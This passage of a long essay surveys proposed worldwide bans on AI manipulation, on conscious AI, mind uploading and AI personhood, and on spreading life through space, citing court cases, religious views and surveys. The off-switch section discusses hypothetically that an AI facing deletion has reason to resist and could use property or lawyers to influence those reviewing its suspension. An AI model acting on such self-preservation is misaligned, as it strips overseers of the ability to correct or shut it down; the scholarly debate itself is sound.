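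Five years later, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998) on the case of three Pentecostal air force officers who had tried to convert airmen and civilians. One airman reported about 80 religious discussions with two of the officers. Another felt obliged to take part because the officers outranked him. The judges found no evidence of threats or inducements, but they upheld the convictions concerning the airmen because a subordinate cannot easily walk away from a superior. They did so even in the case of a third airman, who denied that the officers had pressured him.

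The judges ruled for the officers in the matter of the civilians. One civilian was a woman distressed by the breakdown of her marriage. The officers had told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. The judges found no improper pressure because she had approached the officers herself and was eventually able to break off contact.

The judges in *Larissis* therefore gave more weight to a person's freedom to leave than to their emotional state. By this standard, the missionary's chatbot is acceptable, because a bereaved adult can close it. The patriotic tutor is harder to defend, because its pupils have to attend school and obey their teachers. The same court had already held in a Danish case, *Kjeldsen* (1976), that states must not use schools to indoctrinate children against their parents' convictions.

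The precedent may not fully apply to AI. A Greek appeal court complained that Kokkinakis analysed scripture too skilfully for a woman without religious training to answer him. That was a poor reason to punish a man for a short conversation. But an AI system that beats champion debaters could put almost everyone in her position and talk to millions of people at once. People may also find it hard to leave an AI companion they depend on, even though nobody is stopping them.

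### Who wants protection from whom

Liberals mainly fear manipulation by a person's own government, and they want a ban to bind states first. They also worry that governments would use a ban to silence critics and minorities. Greece's experience supports this second worry. According to figures that Kokkinakis submitted and the Greek government did not dispute, police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, but the courts convicted only 208. The government could not name a case in which the victim was any religious group other than the Orthodox Church.

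Many governments are more concerned about foreign influence. In 1981, over the opposition of the United States and many of its allies, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against interference in other states' affairs, which included a duty to abstain from hostile propaganda. Democracies now also worry about foreign influence campaigns during their elections. A rule against foreign influence could protect voters from an invented scandal, but an authoritarian government could also use it to block accurate foreign news about its crimes.

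Religions that seek converts want freedom to persuade, and countries disagree about how much they should have. In 1977 the Supreme Court of India held that the constitutional right to propagate religion does not include a right to convert another person, and several Indian states forbid conversion by force, fraud or "allurement". Some Muslim-majority states welcome converts to Islam but restrict preaching other religions to Muslims. An evangelical Christian who considers preaching a duty could not accept either arrangement as a worldwide rule.

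These groups would agree more easily on methods of persuasion than on messages. In 2011 the World Council of Churches, the Vatican's office for interreligious dialogue and the World Evangelical Alliance jointly published *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World*, which rejects deception and coercion in missionary work. Many Muslims oppose forced conversion because the Quran teaches that there is no compulsion in religion. A liberal can oppose the same methods because they violate individual autonomy, and a government can oppose them because foreign agents might use them on its citizens.

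### A narrow ban that all sides might accept

Deception about identity is a good candidate for a shared ban. An AI system would have to disclose that it is an AI, and could not impersonate a real person without permission. The EU and China both have disclosure rules, and the law firm Wiggin says chatbots that impersonate people may violate Article 5. It would be harder to agree on a duty to reveal who runs the system. That duty would have helped the woman in Crete, but it could expose a dissident or a missionary in a country that persecutes them. Intelligence agencies would also want exceptions so they could use false identities abroad.

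Disclosure might not protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. Disclosure would still let people refuse a conversation they did not want.

Covert targeting of weakness is harder to define. Almost everyone would forbid an AI system to identify people with dementia and talk them out of their savings. But charities and religions openly seek out people who are poor, ill or bereaved. Kokkinakis objected that the Greek law punished acts that any religion would require, because its forbidden methods included moral support and material assistance. A workable ban would have to focus on secrecy, for example by forbidding an AI system to infer a person's illness or addiction without their knowledge and use it to influence them. Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in the 2025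 experiments, which suggests that honest campaigners would lose little by accepting such a ban, but also that it would only slightly reduce AI's persuasive power.

A ban on directly altering someone's brain to change their beliefs or values, without their free consent, would probably have the widest support. A Catholic could see this as a violation of the soul, a liberal as the destruction of autonomy, and a government as an attack on its citizens. The ban would need a medical exception, since doctors sometimes treat severe mental illness without consent. Supporting the ban is also easy now, because nobody can yet implant a chosen belief. If that became possible, some governments might describe it as a treatment for extremism.

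Inspectors could check for many violations of these three bans by testing AI systems and devices, whereas enforcing a general ban on manipulation would require someone to read and judge private conversations. That would itself seriously threaten freedom of thought.

But the three bans would not prevent manufactured consent. An AI system that was open about its identity could still give each citizen dozens of well-chosen claims in favour of its owner's policy, and many of them might be false. Drafters could add a ban on false claims, but then somebody would have to rule on disputed history and religious doctrine, and most faiths would refuse to let a world authority do that.

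Liberals, governments and missionaries could more easily agree to restrict the global enforcer itself. None of them could be sure whose side it would take, so all would have reason to forbid it to influence opinion about its own powers or the list of prohibitions. The restriction would have to begin before ratification and cover any AI used to mediate the deliberations, because people whom an AI had talked into accepting the list might never see a reason to object afterwards.

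## Bans on creating digital persons and uploading human minds

A digital person might be an AI system or the result of mind uploading, the hypothetical copying or transfer of a human mind into a computer. In either case, people first have to decide whether there is anybody to protect. That question does not arise for a ban on manipulation, which protects people whose minds everyone already recognises.

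Nobody can upload a human mind today, but many neuroscientists take part of the idea seriously. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* reports that respondents gave a median probability of about 40% that memories could be extracted from a preserved brain, though their answers varied widely. Running a whole mind would be much harder than extracting some of its memories.

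### Five separate bans

Campaigners and legislators often run together five different proposals:

- A ban on building conscious AI would stop developers from creating systems that can feel anything.
- A ban on uploading would stop people from turning themselves or others into software.
- A ban on copying would allow digital minds to exist but forbid anyone to duplicate them.
- A ban on AI legal personhood would prevent AI systems from owning property, suing or holding other legal rights. It would not restrict what developers build.
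- A ban on mistreatment or deletion would protect digital minds from the people who control them.

Someone can consistently support some of these prohibitions and oppose others. Most countries punish cruelty to animals without making animals legal persons, so a legislator could deny AI systems personhood and still forbid people to torment them. But *HB 1769*, a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, would declare all AI systems non-sentient and bar them from personhood and marriage. That declaration would make it hard to justify protecting them from cruelty.

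The ban on copying gets the least attention, although it could be the most disruptive. AI companies run many copies of the same model at once, so if their models turned out to be conscious, the ban would outlaw this practice. A ban on copying an uploaded person without consent would be easier to accept. Anyone who stole the file could force thousands of copies of that person to work, or torture them. Fast copying could also give whoever controls the copies a great deal of power.

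### Religious views

The Catholic Church objects to the aims behind much of this technology. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* discusses transhumanism, which seeks to overcome human limits through technology, and posthumanism, which in some forms would replace humanity. It instead gives examples of people who made history more humane, including Mother Teresa, Marie Curie and the Pakistani politician Benazir Bhutto. Cardinal Fernández (2026), who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, quotes the encyclical's conclusion that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed".

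In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which Pope Leo approved for publication, the International Theological Commission writes that the transhumanist quest for immortality expresses a presumption that is "both naive and arrogant". The Commission thinks people naturally long to go beyond their finite condition, but can receive fulfilment only as a gift from God.

Catholics also believe that God creates each soul directly. A Catholic could therefore conclude that a program copied from a patient's brain would not be the patient, and that a scan that destroyed the brain would kill the patient. The same doctrine gives no obvious reason to forbid deleting the program afterwards. But Thomas Aquinas thought the Bible's rules against cruelty to animals helped stop people from becoming cruel to each other, and a Catholic could defend a rule against tormenting a chatbot that feels nothing on the same grounds.

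Other Christians are more hopeful. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to the encyclical, takes up its question of what these technologies will do to uplift "the least among us". Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, affirm that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" for achieving goals such as immortality and resurrection.

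Latter-day Saint scripture teaches that spirit is a refined kind of matter, which makes this position easier to hold. But it also teaches that spirit and body together make up the soul, so a more traditional believer might regard an upload without a body as incomplete. The association does not speak for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Utah, where the church is the largest religious group, banned AI personhood in 2024.

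Jewish law has an old precedent for destroying an artificial person. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. Centuries later, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718) decided that such a being, a golem, could not count towards the ten men required for communal prayer. He also argued that Rabbi Zeira had not committed murder, because the biblical ban on bloodshed protects only a human being formed inside another.

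It is unclear how far this ruling applies to digital persons. An uploaded person began life in the womb, although the software running the upload did not. Rabbi Zeira also destroyed the golem after it failed to answer him, and a modern chatbot could have answered. Rabbis who think speech or understanding matters could therefore reach a different conclusion from those who think only birth matters.

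Islamic scholars also have several relevant principles but no single answer. The Quran teaches that the spirit is God's affair and that people know little about it, which gives Muslims a reason to doubt that engineers could create a spirit or move one. In 1997 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from many Muslim countries, forbade human cloning. Jurists might extend that ruling to copied minds, because Islamic rules on marriage and inheritance depend on knowing exactly who someone is.

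A Muslim jurist, however, need not ask whether a machine has a spirit to decide whether it can be a legal person. Many modern jurists accept that a company or a charitable endowment can hold property, though neither has a spirit. The philosopher Roy Jackson goes further in *Muslim and Supermuslim* (2020), arguing that Islamic thought about human perfection can accommodate transhumanism.

Buddhists generally deny that anyone has a permanent soul. They describe a mind as a stream of mental events, each dependent on earlier conditions, so a machine would not need a soul to have a mind. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a record of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical and karmic conditions were right. Many Buddhists would add that silicon alone could not produce consciousness, since each moment of consciousness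 arises from an earlier one.

A Buddhist who thought a machine could suffer would have good reason to forbid cruelty to it. Buddhist teaching also treats craving for continued existence as a cause of suffering, which is a reason not to want to be uploaded but not necessarily a reason to stop other people from doing it. The sociologist James Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, supports using technology to extend life and enhance the mind.

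### The case for a moratorium on conscious AI

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has made the best-known secular case for a ban. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He mainly fears that developers could create suffering on an enormous scale, because a suffering system would be easy to copy.

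Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it meets at least four conditions. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and experience some of its states as bad. It must also be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it identifies with the bad states and cannot distance itself from them. Researchers could use these conditions to refine the moratorium, and Metzinger accepts that their findings might justify ending it early or extending it.

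Utilitarians who count digital happiness would object to a ban because it would prevent that happiness. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds might gain far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban. It is weaker against a moratorium, because developers could create happy minds later, when they knew how to avoid creating miserable ones.

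Deciding which systems a moratorium would cover is harder, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Functionalists think any system that performs the right computations will be conscious, whatever it is made of. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and the theory's leading defenders conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, even if it perfectly simulated a brain. Other theorists think only living things can be conscious.

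If the functionalists are right, developers might break the moratorium fairly soon, or might already have broken it. If either of the other views is right, developers could keep building ordinary digital AI without ever breaking it, and an upload on an ordinary computer would not be a person. Given this uncertainty, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza advise developers not to build systems whose moral status is unclear. That is sensible, but inspectors would still have to decide which designs had a moral status unclear enough to justify forbidding them.

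### American laws against AI personhood

Legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills that declare AI systems not conscious, deny them legal personhood, or do both. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander studied the bills in *Denying Personhood to AI* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that many of the bills share nearly identical wording and that almost nobody has organised against them.

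The sponsors had different reasons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that in 2022 the Idaho representative Tammy Nichols warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Her bill was mainly a reaction to environmentalists and animal rights campaigners, and AI was almost an afterthought. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) attributes North Dakota's law to fears that digital systems would replace human government.

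Later bills focus on AI. Ohio representative Thaddeus Claggett bases his on the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. He told reporters that a talking donkey would still not be human, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). In Kentucky, Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel wants to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

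Support for the ban looks somewhat like an overlapping consensus, since a conservative Christian and a Democrat worried about corporate crime can each support it for their own moral reasons. But all the evidence comes from one country, and the lack of organised opposition may mean only that few people yet have anything to gain from AI personhood.

The religious argument does not establish everything Claggett needs. A company is not made in God's image either, but it can own property and sign contracts. Church lawyers accepted this long ago. Historians traditionally credit Pope Innocent IV, writing around 1250, with the idea that a monastery could be a fictional person with some legal rights but no soul. The doctrine may rule out giving AI systems human dignity, but it does not rule out giving them limited legal rights, such as the right to hold a bank account.

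The concern about liability is reasonable, but a ban on personhood may do little about it. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy who had spent months talking to its chatbot. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge did not accept this argument, but denying personhood to chatbots would not have answered it, because it relied on the rights of users.

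Some legislators are also deciding whom "do not kill" protects. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah have adopted laws declaring that embryos are people and that AI cannot be a person. These two positions are consistent if personhood depends on human origin. A functionalist who thinks it depends on the capacity for experience could reject both.

The Regulatory Review criticizes all of these laws for settling the question permanently. A law can succeed in denying AI systems property rights, but one declaring that they cannot be conscious only prevents courts from considering evidence that they are.

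### Rights and the off-switch

In *The Rights Monster*, Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre (2026) make a more careful case against AI personhood. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, whose Pro-Human Declaration also opposes AI personhood. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) says it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because AI runs on silicon.

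Hoel and Aguirre consider two routes to personhood. "Natural" persons, such as humans, have inalienable rights because of what they are, while "juristic" persons, such as companies, have some of the same rights because treating them as persons is legally useful. They argue that to be a natural person, an AI system would need a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and includes strong positive and negative feelings. They think the architecture of current systems makes consciousness unlikely. Even if these systems were conscious, they say, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because the systems behave like swarms and lack a single enduring self.

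Hoel and Aguirre oppose the second route because they fear that almost any right granted to AI would lead to more, until machines had disempowered humans. Delaware, for example, is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run entirely by itself. Hoel and Aguirre want people to keep control of AI systems and developers to use "qualiaphobic" designs, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

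The legal scholar Frank Pasquale also compares AI rights to corporate rights, which he thinks have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale 2024) goes further than Hoel and Aguirre by denying that machines are the kind of thing that can have rights.

The opposing view is that rights could make powerful AI safer. An AI system that expects its owner to delete it has a reason to resist. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would have something to lose by breaking the law. Goldstein and Salib make this argument for economic rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) tentatively concludes that natural personhood would fit the law better than corporate personhood for some advanced future systems, though not for those of 2025.

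Several prominent figures, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that such rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer that US law already allows the government to restrict fundamental rights to protect others, provided it follows fair procedures. They distinguish permanent deletion from reversible suspension, which saves the system's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and current state. They think courts could require an off-switch that only suspends the system, even if the system were a person with a right to continued existence, as long as someone regularly reviewed whether the suspension was still necessary.

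Alexander and Simon answer the narrow legal objection fairly well, but not the fear that AI systems would gain too much power. An AI system with property and lawyers could influence the reviewers or buy support before anyone tried to suspend it. For the system itself, an indefinite suspension might also differ little from deletion. Alexander and Simon would reply that a dangerous system may be even harder to stop if it has no rights and no reason to cooperate. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

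The two sides disagree less about present policy than their titles suggest. Alexander and Simon do not want rights for current systems, and they say a ban on developing any system advanced enough to raise the question of rights may well be Plan A. Their proposal applies if somebody builds such a system anyway.

### Cruelty to AI models

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect in November. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the ban applies only to extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In 2025 it had promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

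Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, TechSpot, 2026).

Suleyman's objection is stronger against some protections than others. A company can ban abusive customers without training its models to demand better treatment, though the models may still learn about the rule from public documents. A right not to be deleted would threaten human control more directly. Someone who shared his fear could therefore accept a narrow rule against sadism while rejecting any rule against deletion.

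Suleyman has also urged companies not to build AI that seems conscious. He and Metzinger could agree on some design restrictions, even though Suleyman wants to prevent a false impression of consciousness and Metzinger wants to prevent real suffering.

### What the public thinks

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four psychological studies of how people judge uploading. The studies used versions of a story in which tiny machines replace a scientist's brain cells one by one and copy how each cell works to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Across the four studies, 952 people rated the scientist's actions on seven-point scales.

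Among 268 Americans, condemnation of the scientist rose by 0.11 points with each extra point on a seven-point scale of religiosity, after controlling for interest in science fiction and concern about moral purity. Among 160 visitors to a library in Finland, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for moral concerns such as purity and respect for authority.

Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that religion means something different in the two countries, which is plausible, since Finland is much more secular. But the Finnish sample was too small to rule out an effect as large as the American one. More consistently, people who cared about purity condemned uploading in all four studies, while science fiction fans were more likely to approve. In the library study it made no difference whether the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

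In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) used the same story in a later survey of 1,007 English-speaking adults. They found more approval among people with utilitarian moral attitudes and those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain. The researchers worry that selfish people would be the first to adopt the technology. However, they measured approval of a fictional scientist's choice, and people can approve of that choice without wanting to make it themselves.

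*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) analysed the same 1,007 people's beliefs about the afterlife. Average approval of mind uploading was 4.58 out of 7 among those who thought the conscious personality ends at death, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among those who believed it survives. People who felt that their lives mattered more also approved somewhat less. The average believer in an afterlife was nearly neutral, since the scale's midpoint is 4, and this is little sign of demand for a worldwide ban. However, the analysis was exploratory, and about two-thirds of the participants were atheists or agnostics.

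Banning conscious AI has more support. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues report surveys of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69% supported banning sentient AI, and 38% supported legal rights for it. One in five thought some AI systems were already sentient, so they might have thought developers would already be breaking such a ban.

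Another American survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, found less agreement. It questioned 838 members of the public and 582 AI researchers, and both groups were divided over whether anyone should create AI with subjective experience. Wording may explain part of the difference between the surveys, since people tend to agree with statements put to them. Neither survey covers countries where most people are Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist.

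### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

The table shows how four worldviews might judge each of the five bans, assuming that a digital mind could be conscious. The entries are inferences, and people who hold these worldviews would disagree about many of them.

| Worldview | Building conscious AI | Uploading | Copying | Legal personhood | Mistreatment or deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
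| Catholic who thinks only humans have rational souls | Could accept a ban | Wants a ban | Wants a ban on copying people | Wants no human-like rights for AI | Could ban cruelty but allow deletion |
| Mormon transhumanist | Opposes a permanent ban | Opposes a ban if people consent | Wants a ban only where consent is missing | Opposes a permanent ban | Wants to protect conscious minds |
| Buddhist who mainly wants to reduce suffering | Wants a ban while suffering is likely | Would leave it to individuals | Wants a ban if copies would suffer | Could accept either rule | Wants a ban on cruelty |
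| Utilitarian who counts digital happiness in full | Could accept a moratorium | Opposes a ban if people consent | Wants a ban if copies would suffer | Would judge by the effects | Wants a ban on cruelty but might allow deletion |

A temporary ban on building conscious AI probably has the widest support of the five. Metzinger, Hoel and Aguirre, and Alexander and Simon could all accept some version of it, and so could many people with the religious views described above. But many people assume that conscious AI is a long way off, so some of this support comes from people who don't expect the ban to affect them. If scientists concluded that useful commercial systems were already conscious, the ban would require shutting those systems down, and much of the support would probably disappear.

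A narrower rule against deliberately tormenting a conscious digital mind might have even fewer opponents. The dispute here is mainly about facts. If scientists could reliably detect consciousness and found that an AI system was in agony, few people would still defend torturing it for fun, and the first of Suleyman's two arguments would fail. If they found that it felt nothing, the main reason for protecting it would disappear, though some people would still want to forbid cruelty because of its effect on the person being cruel.

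The detector would not settle the dispute about personhood. Hoel and Aguirre would still fear a loss of human control, Claggett would still believe that only humans bear God's image, and voters would still have to decide whether a conscious machine should get political rights. People would still disagree about whether deleting one of two identical copies is killing.

Whether a patient survives uploading is neither clearly a factual question nor a matter of values. A consciousness detector might show that the uploaded mind was conscious, and that mind might sincerely remember the patient's childhood. But a new person with copied memories would give exactly the same answers, and no one has proposed an experiment that would show which had happened. People who think the patient survives would see a ban on uploading as condemning people to die, while people who think the patient dies would see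 permitting it as allowing a lethal procedure.

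## Limits on spreading life through space

Digital persons would run on computers that inspectors could visit. Life sent to another star would soon be out of reach, so a ban on sending it would have to take effect before launch. A rule could limit three different acts, and someone may want to forbid one of them without minding the others:

- Directed panspermia means deliberately sending microbes to lifeless worlds, in the hope that they will survive there and evolve.
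- Human settlement means that people live permanently in space or on other planets. They might first terraform a planet by changing its air and climate until plants and animals could live there.
- Self-copying probes are machines that would travel to another star, mine material and build copies of themselves to send further. They could carry microbes, frozen embryos or digital persons.

Directed panspermia is probably the cheapest way to spread life to other stars. In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) suggest that humans could soon attempt it. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, they think a 1 kg container of freeze-dried bacterial spores would be large enough. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects that small countries and wealthy individuals could afford a launch.

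Self-copying probes are much further from being built but could spread much more widely. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a civilisation able to capture all the Sun's light could use about six hours of it to launch probes to every reachable galaxy.

### What space law covers

More than 110 states have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, including the United States, Russia and China. The text, in UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, makes space free for all states to explore and use. Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of it by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means. A government therefore may not annex Mars, but its citizens may live there. The treaty also provides for stations on other worlds by requiring states to let each other's representatives visit them.

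Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" when they explore other worlds. The treaty does not define harm, so a supporter of panspermia could argue that microbes on a sterile planet harm nobody. States must also consult each other before an experiment that might interfere with another state's activities. That duty protects other space programmes, but not the planet or any creatures that might evolve there.

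Private missions need authorisation and continuing supervision from a government, but the government may not know what is on board. In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, tiny and very hardy animals. The founder of the American organisation that had supplied them later said he had not told the mission's operators about them.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes guidelines on contamination that it describes as voluntary and not legally binding (COSPAR, 2026). They aim to protect the Earth from anything a spacecraft might bring back, and to protect research into the origin of life. For Mars, the guidelines treat contamination as a driving concern for 50 years after a spacecraft's launch. For icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa, the period is 1,000 years from the start of this century.

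The policy does not ban settlement either. COSPAR says its goals apply in full to a crewed mission to Mars, but accepts that a crew working on the surface cannot keep everything in closed systems. The guidelines also cover only the Solar System. The panel that maintains them includes members from the American, Chinese, Russian, Indian and Emirati space programmes, so experts from rival states can evidently agree to protect other worlds for a limited time and for the sake of science.

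### The case for spreading life

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost when space colonization is delayed. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. He also assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lived for about a century, every second of delay would lose roughly 10²⁹ potential lives. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star instead, the loss would still be about a hundred trillion lives per second.

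These figures count as a loss only if it is good to create additional people and their lives would be worth living. Bostrom also concludes that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than about speed. By his calculation, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The chemist Michael Mautner wants to spread life for a different reason. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, he values all life that reproduces through genes and proteins, and wants as much of it as possible for as long as possible. He measures the amount of life in kilograms of living matter multiplied by years. He estimates that asteroids and comets in the Solar System could support thousands of trillions of people, more than 100,000 times the Earth's population. He would also seed a few hundred young solar systems with life,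 since life on Earth may be the only life there is.

Mautner argues that organisms behave as if their purpose were to survive and reproduce, and that this gives humans a purpose too. Tomasik (2014), who writes about reducing suffering, replies that this confuses two meanings of "purpose", and that what living things tend to do does not determine what people should try to achieve.

The philosopher Oskari Sivula makes a better argument for Mautner's conclusion in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (2022). Sivula imagines the last human alive, who knows that all other life on Earth will die painlessly after her. With a fair amount of effort she could save some fragments of life, but she decides not to. Most people would think she acted wrongly, which suggests that life has value apart from its use to humans. The Earth will stay habitable for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years,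 whereas some small stars will shine for trillions. Humanity might also destroy itself before sending life elsewhere. Sivula concludes that if life is rare, humans have at least a provisional duty to spread it.

The thought experiment is persuasive, but people may be picturing forests and whales rather than bacteria. Someone who values only human welfare could also say that the money would be better spent preventing human extinction.

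Supporters of expansion also disagree with each other. Mautner says that replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life, and he wants biological brains to stay in control, so he would have little enthusiasm for the simulated people who make up Bostrom's larger estimate.

### Suffering on other worlds

Most wild animals die young. Sivula notes that a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season and that only a handful of the young reach adulthood. Many of the others starve or are eaten, and those already able to feel probably suffer. Tomasik warns that terraforming and panspermia could spread such suffering to many planets. He expects most spacefaring minds to be digital, so he also worries about simulated wildlife.

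In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, O'Brien (2021) argues that features of natural selection explain why suffering is so common on Earth, and that it would therefore be predictable on a seeded planet if animals evolved there. He also argues, without relying on weighing pleasure against pain, that people who create sentient beings have duties to them, much as parents do, and that nobody could fulfil those duties to animals that evolved on a distant planet long after the launch.

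The best reply to O'Brien is that nobody knows whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature. Microbes on another planet might also never evolve into anything that can feel. *Centauri Dreams* adds that people choose life for themselves even though all life involves suffering. That answer is weak, because choosing life for oneself does not entitle a person to choose a short and painful one for billions of animals.

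Some defenders of panspermia also say that anyone who opposes creating wild animals elsewhere should want to exterminate those on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a 2025 draft paper, answers this well by pointing out that one can condemn a couple for conceiving a child they plan to abandon without wanting to kill orphans.

Uncertainty about whether wild animals' lives are good is a good reason not to seed planets with life yet. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because researchers might later find that most animals' lives are good or that engineers could design ecosystems with less suffering. It also barely applies to a sealed human colony with no wild animals.

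### War between worlds

The political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes space settlement on security grounds. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that rockets have already made nuclear war more dangerous, and that people who learned to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Settlers on different worlds would grow apart politically and eventually biologically, and they might fight wars more destructive than any on Earth. Preventing those wars might require a despotic government. He would therefore give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future and concentrate on arms control and on uses of space that help the Earth.

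The usual argument against such limits is that settling space would protect humanity from extinction. McLean's *Ethics and Space* quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who did not expect humanity to survive another thousand years unless it spread into space, because too many accidents can happen to a single planet. The argument is strong for asteroid strikes but weaker for engineered plagues and hostile AI, because settlers would take the same technology with them and an early colony would depend on supplies from Earth.

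Distance would make it difficult for a global enforcer to prevent wars between colonies. A signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars and over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. An enforcer near another star would have to act on its own, and people on Earth could not correct it quickly. Someone who cared only about keeping the prohibition list enforceable would therefore have a reason to limit settlement outside the Solar System.

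### Worlds left alone

Some philosophers think a lifeless world deserves respect for its own sake. Sivula discusses Holmes Rolston, who regards both a jumping spider and the planet Jupiter as "projects" of nature, each with its own kind of integrity. Rolston thinks it would be a form of chauvinism to value the Earth and dismiss Jupiter.

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell replies by asking whether people would rather create a world with life or one without, and which they would rather destroy. Most would favour the living world. But this shows only that a living world is more valuable. Someone can value a city more than a desert and still object to building over every desert. Mautner answers more simply that a few hundred seeded systems would leave hundreds of billions of stars untouched.

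The objection becomes much stronger if a planet already has life, which introduced microbes might infect or displace. Sivula compares this to the damage that rabbits and foxes have done in Australia. The physicist Claudius Gros, who proposes a seeding programme called the Genesis Project, would avoid any planet with multicellular life. However, in *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), he is open to seeding a planet that has only microbes if it may become uninhabitable before they can evolve into complex life.

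Mautner points out that interstellar probes would need millions of years to provide conclusive proof of alien life. He would rather accept a small chance of harming alien life than let life from Earth die out.

### Religious and cultural views

Shortly before a private American lander took off for the Moon in January 2024, Buu Nygren, the president of the Navajo Nation, asked NASA to delay it because it was carrying human remains. He said the Moon was sacred to the Navajo and many other Indigenous peoples, and that leaving remains there would desecrate it. NASA had apologised after a similar complaint in the 1990s, but now said it had no control over private cargo. The head of Celestis, which had sold places on board for remains, replied that no religion should dictate which space missions go ahead. The lander took off, but a fuel leak stopped it from reaching the Moon.

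This is a clear example of a contested ban. Nygren wanted nobody, Navajo or not, to put human remains on the Moon, because everyone shares it. But his objection concerned one sacred place, so it does not imply that he would oppose sending microbes to another star.

The religious authority of the United Arab Emirates reportedly ruled in February 2014 that Muslims should not join a one-way trip to Mars, such as the one the Dutch company Mars One was then planning. A committee compared the trip to suicide, because the travellers would risk death without good reason. The ruling concerned the danger to the travellers, so a safe return journey would presumably have been acceptable. Three years later the Emirati government announced a plan for a city on Mars by 2117.

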